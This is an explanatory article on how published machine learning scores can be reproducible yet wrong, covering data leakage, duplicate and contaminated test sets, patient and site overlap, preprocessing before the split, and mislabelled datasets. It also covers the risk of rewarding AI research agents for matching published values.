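# Published machine learning results that were never correct: data leakage, evaluation bugs and rewards for reproducing them

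## What a test score claims, and how a reproducible score can be wrong

Most machine learning papers sum up a method in a number, such as the share of cases it gets right on data that its developers kept aside for testing. Readers use these numbers to choose between methods, and other researchers build on them. Some of the numbers are wrong, for example because test data got into training, the developers picked the best of many test results, or the program that computes the score contains a mistake. Running the original code again may not reveal these errors, since the same code on the same data gives the same wrong number.

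Researchers have written about the problem since well before current AI systems existed. It matters in a new way now that AI agents rerun published experiments by the hundred, because the obvious way to grade an agent is to compare its result with the published one. That comparison is a good grade only if the published result is correct.

### What the score estimates

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 breast scans, 100 of which show a tumour, and wants a classifier, a program that scores how likely a scan is to show a tumour. The developers divide the scans into three sets. The model learns from 600 of them, the training set. The developers use another 200, the validation set, to compare versions of the model and choose settings such as how long to train. They use the last 200, the test set, only once, at the end, to measure the version they have chosen. If each set has the same proportion of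 tumours, the test set holds 20 scans with a tumour and 180 without.

With so few scans, the result depends a good deal on which ones land in which set. Cross-validation reduces this dependence. The developers split the data into, say, five parts of 200, train a model on four parts and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a new model until each part has been the test data once, then average the five scores. No model is tested on scans it was trained on.

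The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases the model gets right. If the classifier is right on 180 of the 200 test scans, its accuracy is 90%. A program that answers "no tumour" every time is also 90% accurate, because 180 of the scans show no tumour. When one answer is much more common than the other, a model that has learned nothing can still have high accuracy. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) lists the use of accuracy in such cases among the recurring faults of scientific work that uses machine learning.

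AUC (area under the curve) avoids that problem. It is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Pairing each scan that has a tumour with each scan that doesn't gives 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs in the test set. If the classifier gives the tumour scan the higher score in 3,060 of them, its AUC is 0.85. A perfect ranking scores 1. The program that always answers "no tumour" ties on every pair, and each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

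The hospital already has diagnoses for these 200 scans, so it doesn't need predictions for them. The test score is useful only as an estimate of how well the classifier will do on new cases of a stated kind, such as next year's scans from the same hospital. If the test cases are not really new, or not of the stated kind, the estimate can be worthless even when the score is calculated correctly.

Even a proper estimate is subject to chance. With 200 scans and a true accuracy of 90%, chance typically moves the score by about two points in either direction, and sometimes by four. The margin is wider when positive cases are rare. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for one published AUC of 0.85 in forecasting civil wars, where the test data contained only 11 outbreaks. This variation is a reason for caution, but it is not an evaluation error. The relevant comparison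 here is between the published value, which is the score printed in the paper, and the honest value, which is the score the same method gets when evaluated correctly. The inflation is the published value minus the honest value.

### Leakage

The best-known source of inflated test scores is leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not be "legitimately available to mine from". What counts as legitimate depends on the use, so a more practical definition is information that reaches the model or its developers during training or selection but would not be available in the use the score is meant to describe.

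Entrants in the 2008 KDD Cup, a yearly data mining competition, had to find breast cancer in mammography data from 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had the disease. *Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) describes how its authors won, in part by looking at the patient identification numbers. Of the 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer; among the rest, whose numbers were all above 100,000, fewer than 2% did. This was probably because the organisers had pooled records from several sources without fully hiding which patient came from where. The pattern held in the test data too, so a model that used the numbers scored better on the test set and would do so on every rerun, even though a new patient's file number in a clinic gives no information about her health.

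The same team won a second contest that year, on detecting pneumonia caught in hospital. The organisers had tried to delete the diagnosis codes that revealed the answer, but the gaps left by the deletions were also informative. The team estimated that the gaps alone were enough for an AUC of 0.84, compared with the runner-up's 0.83.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups. Their Princeton University project page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, has a running list of affected papers, which had reached 648 by May 2024.

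| Group | What goes wrong | In the scan example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | Information from the test set reaches the model before the test | The hospital saved some scans twice, and the copies sit in both sets |
| Illegitimate features | An input contains or stands in for the answer and would not be known when a real prediction is made | The inputs include a drug that doctors prescribe only after finding a tumour |
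| Test set not from the population of interest | The test cases differ from the cases the claim is about | The developers left out every scan on which the radiologists disagreed |

The first group has the most types and the most textbook ones: having no test set, preprocessing all the data at once (to fill in missing values, for example), choosing features with the test cases included, and duplicates. Illegitimate features are harder to list because spotting one takes knowledge of the subject, and a programmer could check the code line by line without noticing it. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a study that predicted high blood pressure and had blood-pressure drugs among its inputs. Anyone who takes the drugs almost certainly has the diagnosis already.

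The third group covers tests on data older than the training data, tests on patients who also appear in the training set, and biased samples. It stretches the word "leakage" somewhat. When developers drop the difficult scans, no information passes from the test set to the model, and earlier writers did not count biased sampling as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes the score too high for the claim that rests on it. The same score can be right for one claim and wrong for another. An AUC of 0.85 on one hospital's scans may be a fair estimate for that hospital and a poor one for hospitals in general. Pneumonia models have failed in this way on images from a hospital that did not supply their training data. So the first thing to find in a paper is the claim that the score is meant to support.

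### Errors that cleaner data would not fix

Even when the sets are properly separate, the features legitimate and the population the right one, a score can be wrong because developers used the test set to select a model. Suppose the hospital's developers train twenty versions of the classifier, measure them all on the test set and publish the best result. Each score is a fair estimate for its own version until the developers pick out the highest, which they chose partly for its luck. If all twenty versions had a true accuracy of 90% and their luck were independent, the best would on average score close to 94%. In practice, versions of one model tend to misclassify the same scans, so the gain is smaller. This is also leakage in the broad sense, since the developers use test results to choose a version, but it has no entry of its own among the eight types. The data files and the final code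 can look perfect, and any surviving evidence is in the record of what else the developers tried.

A score can also be wrong because of a mistake in the scoring code. Say the classifier crashes on 20 of the 200 test scans and is right on 171 of the remaining 180. The scoring script skips the crashes, divides 171 by 180 and prints 95%. A hospital that has to do something about all 200 patients would divide by 200 and get 85.5%, so the printed score is 9.5 points too high. Nothing is wrong with the data, and the model learned nothing it should not have. Leakage usually raises a score, whereas a scoring bug may just as easily lower it, but authors have less reason to look for a bug that makes their method look good.

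### Recomputing a number and checking it

Anyone who downloads the scans and runs the code will get the 95% above, to the last decimal. Whether a score is reproducible and whether it is correct are separate questions, so a paper's score can be both, either one alone, or neither.

| | The published value is right | The published value is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Others can recompute it | Code and scans are public, and the evaluation is sound | Code and scans are public, and the script skips the 20 crashes and prints 95% on every run |
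| Others cannot recompute it | The evaluation was sound, but privacy rules keep the scans inside the hospital | The scans are private, and copies of test scans sat in the training set |

Rerunning a paper's experiment can show whether its score is reproducible, but not whether it is correct. Even a failed rerun doesn't show that the score is wrong, because the authors may have lost a file.

In ordinary usage both papers in the top row are "reproducible". Kapoor and Narayanan think this is a mistake, and call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the authors analysed the data correctly. They use "computational reproducibility" for the narrower standard, which requires only that the authors' own code and data give the printed result again. They object that a result produced by an outright bug passes that standard. They want bugs and other errors of analysis to count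 as failures of reproducibility whenever they change or challenge the finding.

They concede that the field has not agreed on what the word means. The narrow sense has some merit, because it names a property that a machine can test. But passing that test does not justify the conclusions of the broad sense. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that carry out research, notes that releasing code and data does not by itself expose leakage, unreported tuning or variation between random seeds.

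Being able to recompute a number is still valuable because it lets someone audit the result, which means inspecting the data, code and logs to find out whether the published value is right. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that code that runs can still contain errors, but they are easier to find because the inspector does not spend weeks getting the code to start. When they corrected several papers on predicting civil wars, they could not have caught any of the errors by reading the papers alone. Someone can discover the problem in the top right cell of the table, but probably nobody will discover the one in the bottom right cell.

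### Why pay an agent to match a published value

An AI research agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and continue working based on what it finds. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher scores more likely. This requires many tasks and a way to score attempts without a person reading the work.

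Published papers look like a ready supply of tasks with known answers, since each one describes a method and reports the result it gave. A developer asks an agent to carry out the experiment and gives it a match reward of 1 if its result falls within a set tolerance of the published value, and 0 otherwise. The developer doesn't have to work out the answer, because the paper already reports one. A program can grade the result by comparing two numbers, so nobody has to judge the quality of a write-up.

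Some tests already ask agents to reproduce a published result. CORE-Bench checks whether agents can rerun the code behind published papers. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of that benchmark, prints a prompt that gives the agent one result from a paper and tells it to reproduce that result solely by running the paper's code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets one published value per paper, such as an accuracy of 79.42%, and a tolerance around it.

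The approach also scales. *Scientist World* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) used AI agents to turn 1,000 papers into research tasks, with no human review of any paper at any stage. The agents rebuilt each paper's method and compared its numbers with the published ones; 99% came within a small margin. The median paper needed less than half an hour on a graphics processor. Agreement with the paper is a check for admitting the task, and agents that later attempt the task earn their score by improving on the rebuilt method. The published value therefore still influences the baseline they have to beat. If the paper's evaluation code has a bug and the agents rebuilding the method reuse that code, their results will match the paper and the baseline will contain the same error.

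*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes the same problem in its developers' own tasks. They had agents write 9,220 science tasks, each with a reference solution and a verifier, the program that decides whether an answer is correct. Sometimes the solution and the verifier contained the same wrong formula, so the reference solution passed, every correct answer failed, and the task just looked very hard. The developers call this a concordant bug, and it was the leading cause of tasks that only appeared to be unsolvable. To catch it, they use a third, independent check that puts the expected answer back into the original problem. Rerunning a paper's code and comparing the output with its published table has the same weakness, because a mistake in the code also affects the table. A test score can't be checked by putting it back into a problem, so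 the only independent check is to redo the evaluation correctly.

Developers can build tasks from papers without relying on the printed number. *RSI-Forge* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives a separate agent the paper and the task materials, hides the test data from it, has it reimplement the paper's method from scratch, and measures the result directly. In one task, estimating the state of the weather from partial observations, the starting program has an error of 1.786, the reimplemented method 1.390, and an idealised solution 1.156. On a scale where the starting program is 0 and the idealised solution is 1, the paper's method scores 0.396/0.630, or about 0.63. This approach requires a full reimplementation for every paper, and the evaluator can have bugs of its own, but an error in the paper's table does not carry over into the score because the task's own evaluator produces every number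 on the scale.

Rewarding a match with the published value avoids that work, but it relies on the published value being right, or within the tolerance of the correct value. When the difference is larger, the published value is the wrong target. For example, if the target is the hospital's published 95% and the tolerance is one point, an agent that counts the 20 crashes as errors gets 85.5% and earns no reward.

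## Checking that the test cases are new and that the answer is not among the inputs

An audit can begin with the data, before anyone reads the code. The auditor checks whether the test cases are new to the model in the way the paper's claim requires, and whether the inputs reveal the answer. Most of these checks take little effort, though some work only if the auditor can trace where the data came from.

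### Copies of test cases in the training set

Suppose a model diagnoses 75% of new scans correctly, but 20 of the 200 scans in its test set were also in its training set, and it has memorised them. It gets those 20 right and 135 of the other 180, so the paper reports an accuracy of 77.5% instead of 75%. The inflation equals the share of test scans that are copies times the share of those copies the model would otherwise have got wrong, here 0.10 × 0.25, or 2.5 percentage points. If the model got 95% of new scans right, the same copies would add only half a point.

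Flexible models gain most from copies because they can memorise more. A large neural network has millions of adjustable numbers and can fit individual scans, whereas a model with only a handful has to apply one simple rule to every scan, and no single training scan changes that rule much. A nearest-neighbour program, which finds the most similar training case and repeats its label, gets every correctly labelled copy right without learning anything general. Copies can therefore change which method looks best. In the example above, a flexible model that is 74% accurate on new cases would score 76.6% and beat a simple model that memorises nothing and scores 75% with or without copies.

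Exact copies are easy to find. A hash function such as MD5 turns each file into a short code, and identical files get identical codes, so a program only has to look for codes that occur in both the training and test sets. But saving an image again at a different size or compression changes the file and therefore its code. A perceptual hash instead computes the code from the image's coarse pattern of light and dark, so similar images get similar codes.

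Perceptual hashes work badly when all the images look alike. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, audited public collections of brain MRI scans and used a set of chest X-rays as a control. A common perceptual hash flagged 93% of the X-ray test images as copies, although stricter methods found none. So the team shrank each scan to 64 by 64 pixels, corrected for overall brightness and contrast, and computed the correlation between every test scan and every training scan. They counted a test scan as a near-copy if its correlation with any training scan was 0.98 or more. This method flagged none of the X-rays.

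The most widely used of the MRI collections, Nickparvar, has 5,600 training scans and 1,600 test scans in four classes, three for kinds of tumour and one for no tumour. No test file was an exact copy of a training file, but 460 test scans (29%) had a near-copy in the training set. Raising the threshold for a near-copy to 0.995 still left 432. In a second collection, SARTAJ, 22% of the test files were exact copies of training files and 66% had at least a near-copy. The collections also overlap. Nickparvar's compiler built it partly from SARTAJ, and it contains 83% of SARTAJ's scans, so a paper that trains a model on Nickparvar can't treat SARTAJ as independent test data.

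Vangala and colleagues then measured how much the near-copies affected test scores. They trained nine kinds of network on the Nickparvar training set, three times each, and tested them on the full test set and again without the 460 scans. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a network's accuracy on each class.

| Network | Full test set | Without the 460 near-copies |
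|---|---|---|
| Small custom network | 0.589 | 0.622 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.874 | 0.894 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.942 | 0.944 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.950 | 0.950 |

If a network with an accuracy of 0.90 on new test cases had memorised all the near-copies, removing them should have lowered its score by about 0.03. Instead, scores rose by 0.009 on average and hardly changed for any network above 0.9.

The near-copies may still have inflated the score, because the score without them comes from a different set of scans. Suppose the 460 were harder than the rest, so that without memorisation a network would get 85% of them right and 95% of the others. If memorisation raised the 85% to 95%, the measured score would be 95% with or without the 460, but the correct score for the full test set would be 92.1%. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the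 same problem in simulations with language models, where dropping the leaked items recovers the correct score only if the remaining items are about as hard.

The MRI scans show some sign of this. The weakest networks did better without the near-copies, which suggests that the near-copies are harder. Vangala and colleagues tried to settle the question with two general models that had not trained on any of these collections, but one scored 3.5 points higher on the near-copies than on the other scans, and the other scored 10.1 points lower. They also compared which parts of each image influenced one network's answers. About 29% of the influence came from outside the brain for near-copies and 28% for other scans, which they take as evidence against memorisation. This evidence is weak, since a network could also recognise a memorised scan by the brain in it. All nine networks trained with the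 matching scans in place, so a more direct test would be to delete those scans from the training set, retrain, and score the same 1,600 test scans.

So duplication may have inflated these scores a little, or not at all. The result does show that scores are a poor way to detect duplicates, and that a benchmark can be unsound even if its scores hold up after duplicates are removed. Removing near-copies also leaves two other faults in this collection. Some patients appear on both sides of the split, and the source of each image gives a cue to the answer.

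### Test questions in a language model's training text

Large language models first learn from a huge body of text, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Benchmarks are also on the web, often with their answers, so their questions can end up in the pretraining text. This is the same fault as with the copied scans, but the training set is far larger, outsiders can seldom search it, and it may contain the same question many times.

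Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of contamination by deliberately adding copies of a test set to the training text of small language models. They used the test set of MATH, a benchmark, which has 5,000 competition problems. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and their training text contained from zero to 3,162 copies of the test set. Models trained with up to ten copies scored about as badly as those trained with none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

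The gains came entirely from memorisation. When the team changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, the contaminated models did no better than clean ones, which solve almost none of these problems. Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, because the copies then made up a smaller share of the model's training data.

The copies made up a large share of the training text. By the paper's figures, the test set is about 1.4 million tokens (pieces of words) long and the largest model trained on about 7 billion, so 100 copies were 2% of its training text. For the smallest model, they were about 20%. A few copies of a benchmark on the web would be a far smaller share of a commercial model's training text. But commercial models are also far larger, and larger models gained more from the copies, so the threshold of 100 copies can't be assumed to apply to them.

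Light contamination is also hard to detect. Wei and colleagues used pairs of 8-billion-parameter models that differed only in whether the developers had mixed test questions into the training text. They tried several methods of inferring from a model's behaviour whether it had been trained on a question. Most of these methods use the probability that the model assigns to the text. Their AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, for questions that appeared once in the training text, and 0.97 or higher for questions that appeared 64 or 256 times.

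They propose that developers deliberately include some test questions in the training data and record which ones. The known cases then show how a memorised question looks in that model, and ten of them can be enough to calibrate a detector. This helps only the people who train the model. Outsiders can search the training text for the questions if it is public. Otherwise, they can change the wording or numbers in the questions, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, or write new questions after the model has been trained. A large drop in score on reworded questions is good evidence of memorisation, provided the new versions are no harder than the old.

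### Cases from the same person, scan or hospital

Two slices from one brain scan show the same tumour in the same head, but they are different images, so a search for near-copies will often miss them. A model trained on one slice has an advantage on the other that it won't have with a new patient.

A random split does almost nothing to prevent this. Suppose the hospital's 1,000 scans came from 250 patients with four scans each, and the developers put a random 60% of the scans in the training set. A test scan avoids the problem only if none of the patient's other three scans went into training, which has a probability of about 0.4³, or 6%. The other 94% of test scans come from patients who also have scans in the training set. With 13 scans per patient, only about one test scan in 60,000 would avoid the problem.

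The remedy is to split the data by patient instead of by scan, so that all of a patient's scans are in either the training set or the test set. Which group to keep together depends on the claim. If the classifier is meant for new patients at the same hospital, splitting by patient is enough. If the developers claim that it works at other hospitals, all the scans from each hospital have to be in the same set. A watch that learns its owner's gestures can be trained and tested on the same person, but the test recordings should be later than the training recordings.

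Liu and Szirányi (2021) built a system for rescue drones that recognises ten gestures made by people on the ground. The drone will be looking at strangers, so the system should be tested on people it was not trained on. They filmed six people, extracted the positions of 18 body joints from each video frame, and trained a small network on them. They split the data 90% to 10% at random and reported more than 99% accuracy on both sets. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, argues that the split must have mixed frames from all six people. If each person contributed equally, holding out even one would put about 17% of the data in the test set, so a random 10% almost certainly includes people from the training set. It may also include frames recorded a fraction of a second before or after training frames.

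Varga also points out that test accuracy was slightly higher than training accuracy, and three language models that saw the curves agreed that this looked like leakage. This is a weaker argument because Keras, which Liu and Szirányi used, averages training accuracy over a whole pass through the data while the model is still improving, but measures test accuracy at the end of the pass. Test accuracy can therefore be higher without any leakage.

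Varga inferred the frame-level split from the published paper's description and did not retrain the system. With such a split, the 99% does not show how well the system works on people who were not in the training data, and that accuracy is still unknown. To estimate it, someone would have to train on five people and test on the sixth, repeating this until each person had been the test case once. Six people would still be a very small sample. HaGRID, a large public collection of hand-gesture images, keeps each person entirely in the training, validation or test set.

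Pathology has the same problem on a larger scale. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests for models that answer questions about scanned tissue slides. Most of the training sets and the tests draw on one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, yet papers often present the test scores as performance on unfamiliar data. Each slide in the archive has a code that identifies the slide, the patient, and the hospital or laboratory that supplied the tissue, so an auditor can find overlap by comparing codes.

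The training set of WSI-Bench included 83% of the patients in its own test set and every patient in the test set of another benchmark, WSI-VQA. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets shared no patients, but every test patient came from a site that also supplied training slides. If the sites treat different kinds of patients, a model that recognises a laboratory's stain or scanner has a clue to the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could identify which site supplied a slide from the numerical summaries that two widely used image models produce, with AUCs of 0.955 and 0.980. They did not show how much the question-answering models rely on this clue.

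To estimate the inflation, they ran one published model, WSI-LLaVA, on a benchmark in which most but not all of the patients had been in its training set.

| Questions | Patients in the training set | Patients not in it | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 71.8% of 78 | 64.3% of 14 | 7.5 |
| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% of 190 | 61.1% of 36 | 6.3 |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% of 325 | 62.1% of 58 | 3.8 |
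| Diagnosis | 64.8% of 233 | 61.4% of 44 | 3.4 |

All four gaps point the same way, as Zhang and colleagues stress, but they are not four independent results, because the second row is part of the third. The scores on the right also come from few cases. In the first row, 64.3% is 9 right answers out of 14, and one more would have closed nearly the whole gap. In the third row, chance alone typically moves a score on 58 cases by about six points. The overlap of patients is certain because it was found by matching codes, but an inflation of three to eight points is only a plausible estimate.

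Other pathology results suggest the effect can be much larger. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which putting pieces of the same patient's slides in both the training and test sets raised scores by up to 41 points. They recommend cross-validation that keeps all of a site's data in the same fold, and test slides from sites that no major public training set includes. Tests built from the Atlas cannot meet the second recommendation.

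An auditor can sometimes check whether test patients also appear in the training set even when the patient numbers are missing. The Nickparvar brain scans come without patient numbers, but some of the images are from an older release that has them, with 3,064 slices from 233 patients. Vangala and colleagues matched the images to that release and could trace 201 of the 1,600 test scans. Of these, 192 (96%) came from a patient who was also in the training set. The overlap among the other 1,399 is unknown.

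### Training on the future

A forecasting model's training data have to be older than its test data. Suppose a hospital wants to predict each morning how many emergency patients will arrive over the next 30 days. Its developers have ten years of daily records and randomly split the days between training and test sets. The model then learns from days before and after each test day. If an epidemic began in March, the training set would include many March and April days from that year, so the model would predict the epidemic using data from the middle of it, which the hospital wouldn't have when making a real forecast.

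The overlap between neighbouring days makes this worse. The correct answer for 12 March is the number of arrivals over the next 30 days, and the answer for 13 March covers 29 of the same 30 days. If one of these days is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model has trained on almost the same answer it is tested on. A search for duplicate rows would miss this because the two rows have different dates and slightly different numbers.

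Splitting by date, such as training on data up to the end of 2024 and testing on 2025, removes most of the problem. The developers also need to leave a gap by dropping the last 30 days of training rows. The answer for 15 December 2024, for example, depends on arrivals until mid-January 2025, so a model trained on it has information from the test period. The inputs don't need this gap. A forecast made on 5 January can use arrivals from late December because the hospital would have had those figures by then. An auditor can check the split by picking one test date and asking whether the developers could have built exactly this model by that morning.

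Replacing a random split with a split by date usually lowers the score. Part of the drop may come from real changes over time, such as a new clinic nearby that takes some of the patients. If a paper claims to forecast, the corrected score should include that part of the drop, because anyone who uses the model will face such changes.

### Inputs that give the answer away

An illegitimate feature can go undetected however the data are split, because it is in both the training and test cases. Finding one means checking whether each input was recorded before the moment of prediction.

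Court decisions show how hard it can be to remove the answer from the inputs. Suppose developers want to predict whether a human rights court will find that a government broke the law. They download a few thousand past judgments, delete the final ruling from each, and train a model on the remaining text. They split the judgments by date, and there are no duplicates. But judges finish writing a judgment after they have decided the case. The reasoning may state the conclusion in other words several pages before the ruling, so the developers delete that part too and keep only the summary of the facts. Even the summary may hint at the ruling, since a court that has found a violation may describe a prisoner's cell in detail, and one that has rejected the complaint may devote a paragraph to missed deadlines.

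A lawyer with a pending case has none of this text, only the complaint and the documents that both sides filed, so forecasting should be judged by the score on those documents. The score on edited judgments could still be a fair measure of how well a program sorts finished judgments by outcome, a different task that would be useful for organising an archive.

Two quick experiments can help an auditor who doesn't know the subject well. The first is to train a model on each input alone. If a single input gives an AUC of 0.98 on a question that experts find difficult, that input deserves a closer look. The second is to train a model only on things that should not contain the answer and see whether it does better than guessing.

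Vangala and colleagues ran the second experiment on the brain scans. They trained a classifier only on properties of the image files, such as their dimensions, size and compression settings, and not on the images themselves. It distinguished scans with tumours from scans without them with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the networks they trained on the images, the best reached 0.989 and ResNet-50 reached 0.967. The file properties were informative because the Nickparvar dataset took its scans without tumours from one source and its scans with tumours from others, and each source had prepared its files differently.

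The networks cannot read file sizes, but they can pick up traces that the preparation left in the pixels, such as brightness or the effects of resizing. The experiment shows how closely source and diagnosis are linked in this collection. It does not show that any network used the source, but a network would be expected to score in the high nineties whether it had learned to recognise tumours or to tell the sources apart. This may also explain why removing the near-copies made so little difference, because memorising individual scans adds little if the source is enough to do well.

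The team also scored the networks on the 559 SARTAJ scans that do not overlap with Nickparvar, and balanced accuracy fell by only 0.03 on average. But SARTAJ is one of the sources used to build Nickparvar, so this result does not show how well the networks would do on scans from a new source.

File properties also separated the classes of chest X-rays almost perfectly (0.992) when Vangala and colleagues used cross-validation within the training set. But on the official test set the same classifier scored 0.496, which is no better than guessing. The shortcut did not carry over to the test set, so a model that relied on it would have failed the test.

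### Datasets without the claimed labels

None of the checks so far tests whether the labels are what the paper says they are. Since 2023, more than a dozen papers have claimed that AI can tell a person's blood type from a fingerprint, some with accuracies above 90%. The papers used several datasets from Kaggle, a data-sharing platform. Two researchers in Australia, Lars Kooijman and Stephanie Summersby, traced the images to an older public collection that contains no blood types, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026).

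The older collection has 6,000 prints from 600 people. A report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *AI靠指紋測血型研究爆疑雲 逾10篇論文原始資料竟無血型紀錄* (2026), describes how the two researchers used hashes to exactly match more than 6,000 Kaggle images to prints in this collection. The original records give sex, hand and finger, and one of the collection's creators confirmed that they had never recorded blood types. Someone seems to have run a clustering program, which sorts images into groups by appearance, and then named the eight groups after blood types. Some file names still contain the word "Cluster".

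If that is what happened, it explains the high accuracy. The labels came from the look of the prints, so a network can learn the grouping rule from the training prints and apply it to new ones. It would do well even on a clean split by person, with no duplicates and no suspicious inputs. The real accuracy of blood typing from these prints can't be calculated, because nobody knows the blood types of these 600 people. *AI Studies Claiming Fingerprints Reveal Blood Type Used Bad Data* (Phelan, 2026) mentions a separate study of 224 people whose blood was tested, which found no correlation between fingerprint patterns and blood type.

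Kaggle has removed seven of the datasets. In late November 2026 the publisher Elsevier was investigating, and the engineering society IEEE was evaluating the papers it had published. One paper's lead author told Retraction Watch that his team had used the data in good faith and had not known about the problem. That is quite believable, since nothing in the image files or the test scores would have alerted them. To find out, they would have had to trace the images to their origin and read the description of the original collection.

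In another case from the same month, the psychologist Lianne Wolsink noticed that three papers on detecting deception from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, had used a dataset of hers. Wolsink (2026), in *Our dataset does not contain EEG data*, explains that her team had measured skin conductance and breathing, but the papers described recordings from several EEG channels. Wolsink has no experience in machine learning, but that description alone was enough for her to see the error. She and her co-authors wrote to the journal that had published two of the papers. An editor replied within an hour, and within three days the board had decided to retract both. The third paper, a preprint, is no longer online.

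More often the auditor finds no original description to compare with. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues examined two popular Kaggle datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Their university, QUT (2026), reports that 125 peer-reviewed studies used them, although there is almost no information about who collected the data or whether they describe real patients. Scores from such data may be correct, but nobody can establish that they are, which is reason enough not to use them as targets for an agent.

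Wide use of a dataset does not show where its data came from. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reports that a journal has retracted two papers because it could not confirm the origin of their data. One of the datasets involved, the Stroke Prediction Dataset, was still online in July 2026. That month, researchers who had used it in a new preprint defended their choice by saying that more than 100 research articles had used it too. They took that figure from work by Adrian Barnett, one of Gibson's co-authors, that had criticised the dataset as unreliable.

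## Checking what was computed before the data were split

Even when the data files are clean, test information can reach a model through preprocessing, the work developers do on the data before training. They may put the inputs on a common scale, fill in missing values, choose which inputs to keep, or add artificial cases of a rare class. Nearly all of these steps require calculating something from the data, such as an average. If developers run a step on the whole dataset before splitting it, the calculation includes the test cases, and the model trains on data that those cases have influenced.

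The remedy is always to split the data first, do the calculation on the training set alone, and apply the result unchanged to the other sets. In cross-validation, developers have to repeat these steps from the raw data in every round. An auditor can read the code from the top and note every calculation before the split.

| Step | Wrong order | Right order | Warning sign in Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
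| Scaling | Compute the mean and spread of each input over all cases, then split | Split, compute them on the training set, use the same numbers for the test set | `StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)` above `train_test_split` |
| Filling in missing values | Fill the gaps in the whole table, then split | Split, work out the filling rule on the training set, apply it to both sets | `KNNImputer().fit_transform(X)` above the split, or an input file with suspiciously few gaps |
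| Choosing features | Pick the inputs most closely related to the answer over all cases, then cross-validate | Pick them again in every round, from that round's training cases | `SelectKBest().fit_transform(X, y)` above `cross_val_score` |
| Adding synthetic cases | Balance the classes, then split | Split, then add synthetic cases to the training set only | `SMOTE().fit_resample(X, y)` above the split |

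Scikit-learn's `Pipeline`, which bundles the preprocessing with the model, is a good sign. When developers pass a pipeline and the raw data to a cross-validation function, the function refits every step on the training cases in each round. If they add synthetic cases, they need the `Pipeline` from a companion library, imbalanced-learn, which adds the cases only during training. A correct script doesn't rule out leakage, because someone may have processed the data file before the script loaded it, so the auditor also has to ask how the file was made.

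The harm from doing a step before the split depends largely on whether the step uses the test cases' answers and how many choices it involves relative to the number of cases. Calculating an average produces a single number and requires no diagnoses, whereas picking the best 100 of 5,000 inputs involves many choices, all guided by the diagnoses.

### Scaling

Suppose the hospital scales the brightness of its scans by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The developers should calculate both from the 600 training scans, but they use all 1,000. The mean of all the scans will typically differ from the training mean by about 0.026 standard deviations. This difference shifts every scan by the same amount and doesn't depend on the diagnoses. A decision tree, which sorts cases by comparing inputs with thresholds, would make the same predictions either way. Other models might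 change slightly, but with this many scans the effect on the score would normally be too small to notice.

Scaling old and new scans together could matter if the dataset were tiny or the test scans came from a new scanner that made every image brighter. The scaling would then partly correct for the new scanner, using images that the hospital would not yet have when the first new patient arrived. Kapoor and Narayanan, discussing missing values in the appendix to their Princeton University preprint, point out that some models receive cases one at a time and others in batches, and that the test should match how the model will receive them. A hospital that processes a month of scans together can fairly use that month's average.

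### Choosing features from pure noise

The classic demonstration of leaky feature selection uses random data. Each of 50 patients, 25 with a tumour and 25 without, is given 5,000 measurements that are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, so no classifier can be right about more than half of new patients, except by luck. The demonstration uses all 50 patients to pick the 100 measurements whose averages differ most between the two groups, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only those 100.

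For most of the random measurements, the two averages differ by less than 0.3, but the 100 largest differences of the 5,000 average about 0.75. One measurement with a difference of that size barely helps to tell which group a patient belongs to, but all 100 together put the centres of the two groups 0.75 × √100, or 7.5, standard deviations apart. A classifier that assigns each held-out patient to the nearer centre will make almost no mistakes, so the cross-validated error is close to zero, although the true error is 50%.

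Cross-validation doesn't expose the problem because the held-out patients helped to choose the measurements. When the data are split first, each round of five-fold cross-validation uses only its 40 training patients to select 100 measurements. These separate the 40 even better than before, but they don't help classify the other ten, so the error goes back to about 50%.

The size of the effect depends on the numbers of cases and features. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford course notes, illustrates the mistake by choosing the 20 most significant of 1,000 gene measurements using data from all 200 people. If those measurements were pure noise and the groups were equal in size, the same arithmetic would give an error of a little over 20%. That is far below the true error of 50%, but much closer to it than the result with 50 patients and 5,000 measurements.

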